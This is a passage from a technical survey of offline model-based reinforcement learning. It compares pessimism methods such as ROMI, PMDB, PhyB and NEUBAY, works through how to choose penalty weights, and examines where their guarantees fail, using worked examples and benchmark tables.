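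ROMI's target is a true worst case if the model's W∞ error is limited at every state-action pair, but this is a stronger assumption than a limit on W1 error. A model that misses a 10 per cent chance of falling can have a small W1 error and a large W∞ error. If only the W1 error is limited to ξ at each pair, ROMI's target for the next state's value can be too high by up to L_V·ξ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V.

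### How ROMI trains its model

The robust loss compares the average value of the model's predicted next states with the lowest value near the recorded one:

E_data[ ( E_T̂[V(ŝ′)] − min over i of V(s̃_i) )² ].

The states s̃_i are ten copies of the recorded next state s′ with added noise of scale ξ. Ten samples may miss the worst state nearby. If V is linear in a state with 17 coordinates and the samples lie at distance ξ in random directions, the sample with the lowest value captures only a little over a third of the largest possible drop in V. In practice, 30 samples did little better than ten, with average scores of 99.1 and 98.5 on six datasets.

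A model trained only on the robust loss could predict any state with the right value, even a physically impossible one, and the next simulated step would start from that state. ROMI therefore trains the model by maximum likelihood on recorded transitions and uses the robust loss only to weight them. A second network gives each transition a weight between 0.5 and 2. After each model update, ROMI raises a transition's weight if fitting it more closely would reduce the robust loss, and lowers it otherwise. On two mixed datasets, this reduced prediction error over several steps and improved returns compared with training on the robust loss directly.

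Limiting the weights makes training more stable but restricts how pessimistic the model can become. If a foot slips in half of the recorded transitions from some state, weights of 2 for slips and 0.5 for the rest raise the predicted chance of slipping to 0.8. If the dynamics are deterministic and the model can fit every transition, no choice of positive weights changes the best fit, so any pessimism must come from imperfect fitting or from how the model generalises.

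ξ does affect training in practice. Qiao and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 10 on halfcheetah medium-expert, where a larger ξ gave lower Q-values without the collapse seen in RAMBO. Walker2d medium-expert showed no collapse either.

Under their theory, however, the learned Q can be too high by as much as γε₁/(1 − γ), so it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Here ε₁ is at most L_V times the sum of the model's prediction error and ξ. With L_V = 10, a prediction error of 0.02, ξ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, Q could be too high by up to 119, which is more than the full range of returns for the walking robot. The proof also computes the reference value with the fitted dynamics, so it leaves out the error of the fit.

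Qiao and colleagues reran the competing methods for one million training steps. The table averages their scores over twelve D4RL and nine NeoRL locomotion datasets.

| Method | D4RL | NeoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| RAMBO | 67.0 | 42.5 |
| MOBILE | 71.5 | 50.7 |
| Count-MORL | 77.3 | – |
| ROMI | 79.5 | 52.5 |

ROMI beat RAMBO on 20 of the 21 datasets and tied on the other. Its lead over MOBILE depends on the shorter training. MOBILE's published averages are higher than ROMI's, but they come from runs of three million steps. ROMI also used the best-performing ξ for each dataset. On antmaze, it reached the goal in 32 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 16 per cent for RAMBO and 29 per cent for MOBILE.

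### Sampling models and keeping a bad one

Worst-case training optimizes a policy for a single model, however improbable that model is. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, by Guo, Shao and Geng, argues that several policies may perform equally well under the worst model but very differently under the others. It also objects to fixing the set of models in advance, because which models are unfavourable depends on the policy.

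PMDB, a 2022 method, starts from a belief, which is a probability distribution over dynamics models. At every simulated step, it draws N models from the belief and continues with the one that gives the k-th lowest expected value for the next state. In the experiments, the belief is uniform over an ensemble of networks, N is 10 and k is 2. With N = k = 1, the method averages over the belief. As N grows with k fixed at 1, it approaches the worst case.

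Suppose the belief gives a 90 per cent chance that the next state is worth 80 and a 10 per cent chance of a fall, which would make it worth 10. The average value is 73 and the worst is 10. With k = 2, the rule takes the second-lowest of ten draws. At least two draws predict a fall 26 per cent of the time, so the rule gives 61.5 on average. With k = 1 it gives 34.4. With k = 3 it gives 75.1, which is higher than the plain average, so a fairly low k does not guarantee pessimism. This can happen because the rule uses only the draws' ranking, not how bad the worst outcomes are.

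Guo and colleagues varied k on the three medium datasets. Each cell gives the score in the simulator, then the score the pessimistic procedure predicted.

| k | Hopper | Walker2d | Halfcheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106.2 / 91.6 | 82.6 / 33.3 | 70.7 / 63.1 |
| 2 | 106.8 / 105.2 | 94.2 / 77.2 | 75.6 / 67.3 |
| 3 | 90.8 / 106.6 | 105.1 / 82.5 | 77.3 / 70.1 |

Less pessimism improved the policy for walker2d and halfcheetah. For hopper, k = 3 gave a worse policy, and the predicted score was no longer below the real one.

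PhyB, the method in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, samples ten models and averages the five with the lowest next-state values. The weights are proportional to e^(−q/c), where q is a model's value for the next state and c is 0.33, so a model whose q is 1 lower than another's gets about 21 times the weight. In the example with falls, a single falling model among the ten would get nearly all the weight, making PhyB about as pessimistic as PMDB with k = 1. Several models therefore contribute substantially to the average only when their values are close relative to c.

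Replacing PhyB's weighted average with a single model from the selected five lowered the mean score on twelve datasets from 103.1 to 92.0. On the three medium-expert datasets, keeping eight of the ten models instead of five raised the mean from 112.8 to 115.2, but keeping four lowered it to 106.3. PhyB's theorem bounds how far its estimate can exceed the true return on average. With these settings and γ = 0.99, the bound is 53 even if the true dynamics are certain to be among the sampled models.

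PhyB averaged 91.0 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB and 68.0 for RAMBO. PhyB and PMDB each used the same settings on every dataset, which makes their results more useful to someone who cannot test policies first. On a currency-selling task with a random exchange rate, PhyB scored 101.6, RAMBO 99.6 and PMDB 85.5.

### Averaging without a penalty

Ni and colleagues go further and maximise the average return over the plausible models with no penalty. Their policy takes the history of states, actions and rewards as input, so it can learn during deployment which model fits the environment.

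They illustrate this with two actions and a log that contains only the first, which has a mean reward of 0.5. A sufficiently pessimistic learner always repeats the first action. A learner that averages over models has a reason to try the second and keep it if its reward is higher. Suppose it tries the second action for ten steps of a hundred-step episode, then chooses the better action for the rest. On average, it earns 47 if the second action's mean reward is 0.2 and 80 if it is 0.8, while the pessimistic learner earns 50 in both cases.

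Without a penalty, something else has to control the overestimation of Q. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, relies on long simulated runs. A target computed over H steps is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_{H−1} + γ^H Q(h_H,a_H),

where h_H is the history at step H. The discount shrinks any error in the final Q. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 50 adds 47.5 to the target after 5 steps, 26 after 64, 3.8 after 256 and 0.3 after 512. In exchange, the target depends more on the model's predicted rewards, so the model has to stay accurate for much longer.

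NEUBAY trains 100 networks and uses one for each simulated run, as if that network were the true dynamics. A run ends when the networks disagree more than they do on any recorded pair, or when the episode would end. Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY gives no negative reward at that point and still adds the estimated future value. Layer normalisation, which fixes the size of a network's internal features, limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In a test on halfcheetah medium-expert, predictions made without layer normalisation diverged after about ten steps.

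ROMI's simulated runs on locomotion tasks last two or five steps, about as long as MOPO's. On 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's run lengths is between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest runs last between 256 and 1,000 steps.

Ni and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows average scores, excluding adroit and antmaze tasks on which the method scored zero.

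| Version | D4RL locomotion (12) | NeoRL (9) | Adroit (3) | Antmaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, no penalty | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Runs end at the 99th percentile of recorded disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| Runs end at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Penalty weight 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
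| 5 networks instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

Ending runs earlier hurt performance most on the locomotion and Adroit tasks. Ni and colleagues found severe overestimation of Q in the runs that collapsed, which is consistent with their argument. The results with a penalty are weaker evidence against penalties, because the other settings had been tuned without a penalty.

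### Where averaging wins and loses

On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, the newer methods score about the same whichever way they combine the models.

| Method | Treatment of plausible models | Average | Tuned for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | Adversarially trained model | 67–69 | Yes |
| ROMI | Lowest value near the next state | 79.5 | Yes |
| PMDB | Second lowest of ten | 79.9 | No |
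| NEUBAY | Average over 100 | 80.1 | Yes |
| PhyB | Weighted average of the lowest five of ten | 81.7 | No |

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Across 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL, NEUBAY had the highest mean score on seven, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It raised the best score from 27.9 to 34.1 on walker2d random, from 95.5 to 106.4 on walker2d medium, and from 74.1 to 91.3 on a robot-hand task with a pen. But on hopper medium it scored 54.2, about half the best result of 110.8. Across the six antmaze datasets, it averaged 28.8, less than half of LEQ's score, and on NeoRL it scored 8.6 points below VIPO.

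Ni and colleagues group the datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with better recorded behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. The low-quality result fits the two-action example, since repeating recorded behaviour gains little when that behaviour is poor. When coverage is narrow, many of the networks being averaged can overestimate how well the policy performs.

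A penalty repaired some of the failures, raising the score on hopper medium from 54.2 to 105.8 and on hopper random from 24.5 to 48.2, though each needed a different weight. It hurt performance on antmaze, where the data are also narrow, so narrow coverage alone does not show that a penalty will help. Long runs and penalties can also work together. ADM-v2, a 2026 method from Ni and colleagues, simulates whole episodes with an uncertainty penalty and benefits most from long runs when the penalty is strong.

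The policy's memory mattered less than the two-action example suggests. Removing it lowered the D4RL locomotion score by 4.3 points and raised the NeoRL average by 2.1, but nearly eliminated success in antmaze. Much of NEUBAY's performance on locomotion therefore comes from how it trains in the model rather than from trying things out after deployment. Ni and colleagues recommend restoring the penalty where a failed trial could cause harm.

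## How large should the penalty be?

The penalty's weight, α or λ, has to be chosen. If the weight is too small, the policy still exploits overestimated values. If it is too large, the policy copies the logged behavior or, with a model penalty, avoids everything the model is uncertain about.

### Too little and too much

Suppose the log contains one torque b in some state, and the learned Q rises by g per unit of torque around it. With a squared action penalty, a policy that outputs b + x maximises

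g x − α x²,

so the best move is x = g/(2α).

Suppose g = 10 and moving by x actually changes the return by 10x − 20x². The learned Q then has the right slope at b but misses the curvature farther out, where the log has no data to correct it.

| Weight α | Move x | Gain according to the learned Q | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
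| 40 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best weight is 20, because the penalty then adds exactly the curvature that the learned Q lacks. Halving the weight eliminates the gain, whereas doubling it reduces the gain by only a quarter. In this example, a user who is unsure is therefore better off choosing a weight that is too large than one that is too small.

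A penalty proportional to the distance itself, such as αW1, acts more abruptly here. The policy does not move if α is above 10, and it moves as far as the torque limits allow if α is below 10.

Liu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with trained policies. In their test problem, a point moves around a plane in small steps, the data fill a square of side 1, and the goal lies inside the square, 0.1 from its edge. They trained ScorePen-MORL, Count-MORL and MOBILE with eight weights from 0.25 to 2. At low weights, all three methods produced policies that headed out of the square. As the weight rose, performance improved and then declined. Only ScorePen-MORL found the best path at any weight. The policies from the other two methods avoided the edge but also stayed away from the goal, because tuning the weight cannot fully correct a penalty that has the wrong shape.

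### The weight has units

If we multiply every reward by ten, the slope in the example becomes 100. With α still at 20, the move grows from 0.25 to 2.5, which is more than the full range of torques from −1 to 1. We would have to raise α to 200 to restore the old policy. λ would also have to grow tenfold, since a fixed λ deducts the same amount from rewards that are now ten times larger.

Reward scale is one reason published weights differ so much. *Flow Q-Learning* searched for α between 3 and 1,000 on most tasks, but between 1,000 and 30,000 on the adroit robot-hand tasks, where returns are much larger. In its experiments that continued with online training, the selected weights ranged from 3 in the largest D4RL mazes to 1,000 on a 4×4 button puzzle. Rewards per step can be as low as −16 in the OGBench manipulation tasks but are never below −1 in its locomotion tasks, so scale alone could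 account for a factor of up to 16 between the two groups.

The right penalty weight also depends on the units of distance. Omura and colleagues chose α = 20 for locomotion and antmaze and α = 400 for kitchen. They needed large values because Q-DOT squares the differences between actions, which are usually below 1. A move of 0.05 has a squared length of 0.0025, so even a weight of 400 deducts only 1. They tried no weight above 400, so a larger one might have done better on kitchen.

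Some methods divide Q by its average absolute value in each batch before adding the penalty, so multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the policy unchanged. *Flow Q-Learning* did not normalize Q this way in its own experiments, but recommends doing so for new tasks and first trying penalty weights between 0.03 and 10.

Normalising Q does not remove the need to tune the penalty weight. ReBRAC, one of the methods the paper reran, normalises Q in the policy update, but its selected action-penalty weights still ranged from 0.003 in the four-legged robot's mazes to 1 for moving a single cube. According to the paper, the right weight also depends on how far the recorded behaviour is from optimal. If that behaviour is poor, the policy has to move further from it.

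Normalisation also responds to changes in the rewards that should not matter. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 100 when γ = 0.99, but it does not change which actions are best. If the average absolute Q was 50, it becomes 150, and the policy's move shrinks to a third.

### Sizing the penalty by counts

The bounds derived earlier give a weight for the penalty, but it depends on constants that users rarely know. Using a safe upper limit instead gave the leaning robot a penalised return of −66.

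Finite-sample theory instead ties the penalty to the amount of data. For a million candidate models and 99 per cent confidence (δ = 0.01), the count-based bound on total variation that Liu and colleagues quote is 0.19 after 1,000 samples of a state-action pair and 0.06 after 10,000. With 36 samples or fewer, the bound is above 1, the largest possible total variation, so it gives no information about the model's error.

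The number of candidates matters little, because the bound depends on it only through a logarithm. A trillion candidates would raise the bound only from 0.19 to 0.25. The confidence level applies to a single pair, so covering a thousand pairs at once requires dividing δ by a thousand, which raises the bound from 0.19 to 0.23.

Multiplying the errors after 1,000 and 10,000 samples by λ = 99 gives penalties of 19 and 6 per step, while the robot's reward is at most 1 per step.

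A smaller penalty is possible if it takes account of how much the next state's value varies. In their 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues compare two penalties for problems with finitely many states and actions. The simpler one uses only the range of V. Without its constant and logarithmic factors, it is

1 / ( (1 − γ)√n ).

The other uses the variance of V(s′) under the fitted model:

√( Var(V(s′))/n ) + 1 / ( (1 − γ)n ).

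Suppose γ = 0.99 and the next state's value has a standard deviation of 5. After 1,000 samples, the first expression gives a penalty of 3.2 and the second gives 0.26. After 10,000 samples, they give 1.0 and 0.06. Chen and colleagues prove that value iteration with the variance-based penalty needs the smallest possible number of samples, up to logarithmic factors.

Their algorithm never lets a penalised value fall below zero, the lowest possible return when rewards are not negative, which rules out estimates like −66. For pairs missing from the log, the penalty is slightly more than the full range of V.

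The algorithm also does not require knowing in advance how well the data cover the best policy, because the counts raise the penalty wherever data are scarce. But its formula still contains a constant, and the theorem requires only that this constant be large enough. The counts therefore determine how the penalty varies across state-action pairs, but the overall multiplier must still be chosen.

### Setting a distance budget

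A user can set a limit on the average distance instead of a weight, as in DeFlow. The program then adjusts α as a Lagrange multiplier, raising it whenever the average distance exceeds the limit.

In the one-state example, a budget of 0.25 on the size of the move gives x = 0.25 for any slope steep enough to use up the budget. For g = 10, α settles at 20, and if we multiply the rewards by ten, α automatically rises to 200. A budget removes the dependence on reward scale, but the user still has to decide how far the policy may move. In the example, a budget of 0.5 gives a true gain of zero. DeFlow's scores were also sensitive to its limit.

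BEAR, the method from *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, sets a budget for the MMD between the policy and a fitted model of β. When Wu and colleagues ran it with the recommended budget of 0.05, the penalty weight α kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never met the budget. They concluded that BEAR was in effect applying an ordinary penalty with a large weight. If a policy cannot meet its budget, α grows until training stops, so the effective weight depends on how long training runs.

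Wu and colleagues then compared fixed weights with budgets on their four simulated robots, choosing weights from 3 to 300 and budgets from 0.015 to 1.5. Both approaches usually produced policies much better than the partly trained policy that generated the data. Fixed weights had a consistent but modest advantage. The comparison covers only MMD penalties in the policy update, so it does not show that budgets are worse for other distances.

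### Searching with the simulator

Researchers usually choose the penalty weight for published scores by grid search. They train a policy with each candidate weight, run all the policies in the simulator and keep the weight with the highest return.

Each distance needs its own search range for the penalty weight. Wu and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 10 for KL, from 0.3 to 30 for W1 and from 3 to 300 for MMD. When they reused the best MMD settings for KL, KL appeared to be the worse penalty, but the difference disappeared once they tuned KL separately. A comparison between penalties can therefore reflect which one the researchers tuned.

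Penalties also differ in how much a poor setting hurts performance. Wu and colleagues found MMD and KL with a fitted β about equally sensitive to the setting. The discriminator versions were more sensitive, which they suggest is because these versions train two networks against each other. The value penalty scored better than the policy-only form but was slightly more sensitive. In preliminary tests with smaller datasets, Wu and colleagues had trouble finding any setting that worked well across several random seeds.

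Omura and colleagues had similar trouble with their discriminator baseline. They began with the W1 grid from 0.3 to 30, but the policy's actions sometimes strayed far from the recorded ones, so they added weights of 100, 225 and 400. They ended up selecting weights of 3 for locomotion, 1 for antmaze and 30 for kitchen, all within the original grid.

Testing candidate policies in the real environment violates the premise of offline learning. A hospital that could try thirty dosing policies on patients would not need to learn from a fixed log, and it could use the new data from those trials to improve the policies directly.

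Testing can also take more steps than the recorded data contains. Wu and colleagues scored each trained policy by its last ten evaluations of 20 episodes each. Testing 30 settings on five datasets this way takes 30,000 episodes for each variant and robot, even with one random seed. At up to 1,000 steps per episode, that is up to 30 million steps, compared with 5 million in the five datasets combined.

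These scores show how well a method performs when the right penalty weight is already known. *Flow Q-Learning* reduces this problem on OGBench by tuning the weight on one task in each environment and reusing it for the other four. A company with a good simulator of one task could tune the weight there and reuse it for related tasks, if the rewards and data quality are similar.

### Choosing from the data alone

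Picking the weight that gives the highest penalised value is a poor rule, because it always favours the smallest weight. Lowering α or λ raises the penalised value of every policy that incurs a penalty, so the maximum over policies cannot fall. In the one-state example the maximum is g²/(4α), which is largest at α = 5, where the true gain is −10.

The learned Q without the penalty is not a reliable guide to performance either. Wu and colleagues plotted the average Q at the end of training against the return in the simulator, for many settings and random seeds. Q predicted the return poorly, even in runs where its values stayed within a plausible range.

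Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that other policies produced. Importance sampling, a classical method, reweights each logged episode by the product of π(a|s)/β(a|s) over all its steps. The estimate is unbiased if β is known and covers π's actions, but the products can vary enormously.

Suppose the logged torques follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 in every state, and the learned policy shifts them by x = g/(2α) without changing their spread. The average squared weight over 100 steps is then e^(100x²/0.01). Dividing the number of logged episodes by this average gives roughly the number of unweighted episodes that would be equally informative. With g = 10 and 10,000 logged episodes, the results are as follows:

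| Weight α | Shift x | Equivalent number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 7,800 |
| 300 | 0.017 | 620 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.05 | Fewer than 1 |

The method can evaluate policies that hardly differ from the log, but these offer little improvement. In the one-state example, the best weight is 20, which is far outside the usable range.

Other estimators avoid the long products by fitting a Q-function for the candidate policy or by running the policy in a learned dynamics model. Both rely on extrapolation where the policy departs from the data. A weaker penalty allows larger departures, so the estimates tend to be least reliable for the smallest weights.

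In 2019, Wu and colleagues described off-policy evaluation as an open problem, with limited success on complex control tasks. They pointed out that tuning only requires ranking the candidates correctly, which may be easier than estimating their returns accurately. An error shared by all candidates leaves the ranking unchanged, but if returns are overestimated more as the penalty weight shrinks, the ranking will favour the policies that stray furthest from the data.

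Noise adds a further bias. If thirty candidates are equally good and their estimated returns have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 20 too high. Selecting a weight by its estimated return is therefore prone to the same kind of overestimate as selecting an action by its estimated Q-value.

In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) recommends checking coverage before relying on any improved policy, for example by estimating how much more often the policy would visit a region than the region appears in the data. Where coverage is poor, Steier advises reporting an interval for the policy's return instead of a single figure, and waiting for more data before deploying the policy. This procedure can rule out a penalty weight that is too small, but it cannot identify the best remaining weight.

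### Weights that vary by state or change during training

A single weight is also a compromise between states. Suppose the learned slope is 10 in two states, but the true changes in return are 10x − 20x² in the first and 10x − 200x² in the second. The best weights are 20 and 200, which gain 1.375 in total. The best common weight is 110, which gains 0.45, about a third as much. The penalty should be weaker in states where the learned Q can be trusted over a longer distance. Using counts does part of this by making the penalty larger where data are scarce.

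In 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined a penalty that varies by state with weights that change during training. Their method, DURL, trains several Q-networks and penalises the standard deviation H(s,a) of their values instead of a distance. One weight multiplies H in the bootstrapped targets for recorded transitions. A second weight, ω, applies to actions that the current policy draws in recorded states. DURL spares those actions to which a density model assigns the highest probability. At the others, it trains Q towards

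Q(s,a) − ω H(s,a).

The program adjusts ω by minimising ω times the average absolute difference between this target and the current estimate. For positive ω, that difference is exactly ωH, where H is the networks' disagreement, so the loss is ω² times the average disagreement and is smallest at ω = 0. The published rule can therefore lower ω, but nothing in it would raise ω. It also lowers ω faster when the networks disagree more, although greater disagreement would seem to call for more pessimism.

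This may be why the starting value still matters. On walker2d medium, DURL did best when ω started at 5 and worst when it started at 3. Those values are close together, which makes ω hard to choose for someone who cannot test the result. The first weight's starting value mattered much less, and values from 0.0001 to 0.1 all worked well. The number of spared actions also needed tuning, and 100 worked better than 50, 600 or 1,100.

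DURL averaged 84.5 on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 78.8 for the best competing method in the paper. In an ablation on walker2d medium, adjusting the weights helped more than the density filter did. But Wang and colleagues compared the adjusted weights with only one fixed pair, 0.1 and 1.0, so the ablation does not show whether adjustment beats well-chosen fixed weights. BRAC tuned both its fixed and its adjusted weights, and the fixed weight did slightly better.

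## Where do the guarantees fail?

If a policy does worse than the lower bound behind its penalty, one of the bound's assumptions must be false. Some of these assumptions, such as smoothness, fail for physical reasons. Another, about how the program optimises the penalised return, went largely unexamined until 2024.

### Falls and contacts

The W1 bound for learned dynamics depends on a Lipschitz constant L_V for the value function. The earlier limit on L_V is L_r/(1 − γK), where L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward and K is that of the dynamics under the policy. With L_r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit rises steeply as K passes 1.

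| K | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on L_V | 9.2 | 100 | 198 | 917 | None |

Two nearby postures that drift apart by just over 1 per cent per step are therefore enough to leave the formula with no answer.

The formula can fail even when V isn't rough. Asadi and colleagues describe a grid of cells in which an obstacle can stop one agent while its neighbour moves on, so the distance between them can double in one step. K is therefore 2, and the formula fails for any γ of 0.5 or more. But different cells are at least 1 apart, so if values lie between 0 and 100, L_V cannot exceed 100.

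A fall is worse because V itself jumps. Suppose a robot that leans less than 10 degrees recovers and earns 100, while one that leans further falls and earns nothing. Two leans on either side of 10 degrees differ by 100 in value however close they are, so no finite L_V exists. A foot that touches the ground slightly too early can produce the same kind of jump. Random disturbances smooth the jump. If a gust changes the lean by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the expected return falls by at most 40 per degree of initial lean.

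A better reply is to treat the jump separately. Suppose V is a function with Lipschitz constant L plus a jump of height H at the tipping point. For any coupling of predicted and true next states, the one-step error G satisfies

|G| ≤ L · (average distance) + H · (chance that a pair straddles the tipping point).

With L = 10, an average distance of 0.02 and H = 100, the limit is 0.2 if no pair straddles the tipping point and 1.2 if 1 per cent of them do. The penalty can then stay small during ordinary walking and grow near a fall. But this requires knowing where the tipping point is, and a log of competent walking contains no falls from which to locate it.

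Yu and colleagues call the Lipschitz assumption "generally impossible to verify in our setting". Two similar states with very different values can show that a proposed L_V is too small, but the data can't confirm that it is large enough, because the value may jump between recorded states. Using total variation avoids the assumption but gives the much looser bounds described earlier.

### The midpoint between two recorded actions

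Suppose a log records drivers passing an obstacle by steering left (−1) or right (+1) equally often. Nobody drives straight (0), because they would hit it. The table compares two policies with the log.

| Measure | Always right (+1) | Always straight (0) |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 1 |
| W2² | 2 | 1 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
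| Total variation | 0.5 | 1 |
| KL | 0.69 | Infinite |
| Distance to the nearest recorded action | 0 | 1 |

Shifting the logged actions to "always right" moves half of the probability mass a distance of 2, so the mean squared distance is 2. Shifting them to "always straight" moves all of the mass a distance of 1, so the mean squared distance is 1. With a squared penalty of weight α, the policy therefore steers right only if the learned Q-value for doing so is at least α higher than the one for driving into the obstacle. Raising α makes this worse, because a strong squared penalty pulls a policy that takes one action per state towards the average of the recorded actions, even if the log never contains that action.

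W1 is the same for both policies here. When actions lie on a line, W1 is lowest at the median, which can always be a recorded action. With more action coordinates, the point where W1 is lowest need not be a recorded action. If the log contains three equally common actions at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, W1 is 0.67 for a corner and 0.58 for the centre. These examples are consistent with the bound on overestimation, which assumes only that the errors on recorded actions are small on average and so allows large errors on the left and right to cancel.

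*BRAC+* reports a failure that may be of this type. On the halfcheetah and walker2d medium-expert datasets, which combine data from two policies, an MMD penalty did no better than imitation, while the same algorithm with a KL penalty did far better. On four other datasets, the two penalties performed similarly or KL was slightly ahead. Wu and colleagues had found little difference between divergences, but they collected each dataset with one partly trained policy plus noise, so their data probably had fewer states with two separate groups of actions.

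The paper attributes the failure to a narrow policy minimising MMD by settling between two peaks. The table shows that this depends on the kernel. It happens with a wide Gaussian kernel but should not happen with the Laplacian kernel e^(−d/c) in the paper's illustration. If k is the kernel's value at distance 1, driving straight has an average similarity of k to the log, while steering right has (1 + k²)/2, which is never smaller. The explanation may therefore be incomplete. The experiment also used only three random seeds and did not test a Wasserstein penalty.

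One reply is to use a richer policy. A policy that steers left half the time and right half the time is at distance zero from the log, and a method that moves each recorded action separately does not inherently pull them together in the middle. When Mu and Zhang tested DeFlow on data that were half human and half expert, it scored 37 and FQL scored 21. In a plot of selected states from the two-cube task, some of FQL's actions fell between groups of recorded actions, while DeFlow's stayed closer to the recorded ones.

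Abandoning a bad group of actions still incurs a large penalty, however. If steering left is the worse choice, the squared penalty is 4α for each action moved all the way to the right, but α for each one moved to the middle.

Support-based penalties take a different approach. They ask whether β ever takes an action, not how far the policy's whole distribution lies from β's. BRAC+ counts an action as supported if β gives it a probability density above a threshold, and accepts a policy if the average density of its actions exceeds that threshold. To enforce this, it limits the KL divergence and fixes the policy's entropy H, a measure of its spread. By definition,

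KL(π‖β) = −H − E_π[ log β(a|s) ].

If KL(π‖β) is at most c, where π is the learned policy and β is the behavior policy, then actions drawn from π have an average log-density under β of at least −(H + c), where H is the entropy of π. Their average density under β is therefore at least e^(−(H+c)). Steering right passes a test for this minimum density, but driving straight fails it.

A density test needs a model of the behavior policy β, and it ignores how far apart actions are, which was the reason for using Wasserstein distances. BRAC+ also did worse than conservative Q-learning on randomly collected data, which the paper attributes to the KL penalty keeping the policy stuck in one of several separate groups of actions.

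Ran and colleagues use the distance to the nearest recorded action, which keeps the geometry and still favours steering right. But an action can be in the log without enough data to estimate its value well. In the two-armed example, the second action has a distance of zero but only one sample, and that sample misleads the learner about 16 per cent of the time. A support-based penalty therefore still needs to account for how often an action occurs.

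### An error estimate that is too small

The model penalty requires an estimate u that never falls below the model's true error. To see what happens when it does, let the shortfall at a state and action be the amount by which the true error exceeds u, or zero if it doesn't. Let S(π) be the expected discounted sum of shortfalls along π's path in the model. Repeating the proof of the main theorem gives

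J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π) − λS(π) − λS(π̂).

The guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfalls. The last term is the most dangerous because it depends on the shortfalls that the learned policy meets, and training favours policies whose predicted return is too high. In the earlier hip-angle example, the model was wrong by 0.30 but the penalty reflected only 0.01, a shortfall of 0.29. If the learned policy meets such a shortfall in a tenth of its 100 discounted steps, S(π̂) is 2.9. With λ = 9.9, its return may be about 29 lower than the theorem guarantees.

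Liu and colleagues argue that estimates are least reliable at "cliffs", places where the density of the data changes abruptly. A physical limit on a joint can create one. Their summary of the theory behind Count-MORL shows why cliffs matter. Grouping similar pairs makes its counts approximate, which adds a term to the bound on overestimated return:

γR/(1 − γ)² · ε,

where R is the largest reward and ε is the largest difference, over all pairs, between the error bounds computed from approximate and true counts. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 9,900, so a difference of 0.01 at a single pair contributes 99. At a cliff, an empty region may share a hash code with a well-visited one, and ε can then approach 1.

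In the test problem with the point on a plane, Count-MORL's penalty did not line up with the edges of the data. MOBILE's penalty rose near the boundary but matched the data density poorly there. ScorePen-MORL's penalty followed the square closely, and it was the only method that found the best path.

This is clear evidence that the penalties have the wrong shape, but weaker evidence that the shape hurts performance. The reward in this problem is e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the goal, so a policy that stops 0.1 short still earns 99.5 per cent of the maximum reward at each step. On real datasets the true density is unknown, so nobody can check directly whether ScorePen-MORL scores higher because of how it handles cliffs.

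A user can at least look for shortfalls in u by training the model on data from one controller and testing u on data from another, much as Lu and colleagues did. This test covers only the states that the second controller visited, and the new policy may visit others.

### States at the end of a simulated run

With a perfect dynamics model, every u could be zero, and maximising the penalised return should give the best policy. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. With no model error, the penalties in MOPO, MOReL, MOBILE and similar methods vanish, so the results in the second column apply to all of them. RAVL is their own method.

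| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
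| Halfcheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |

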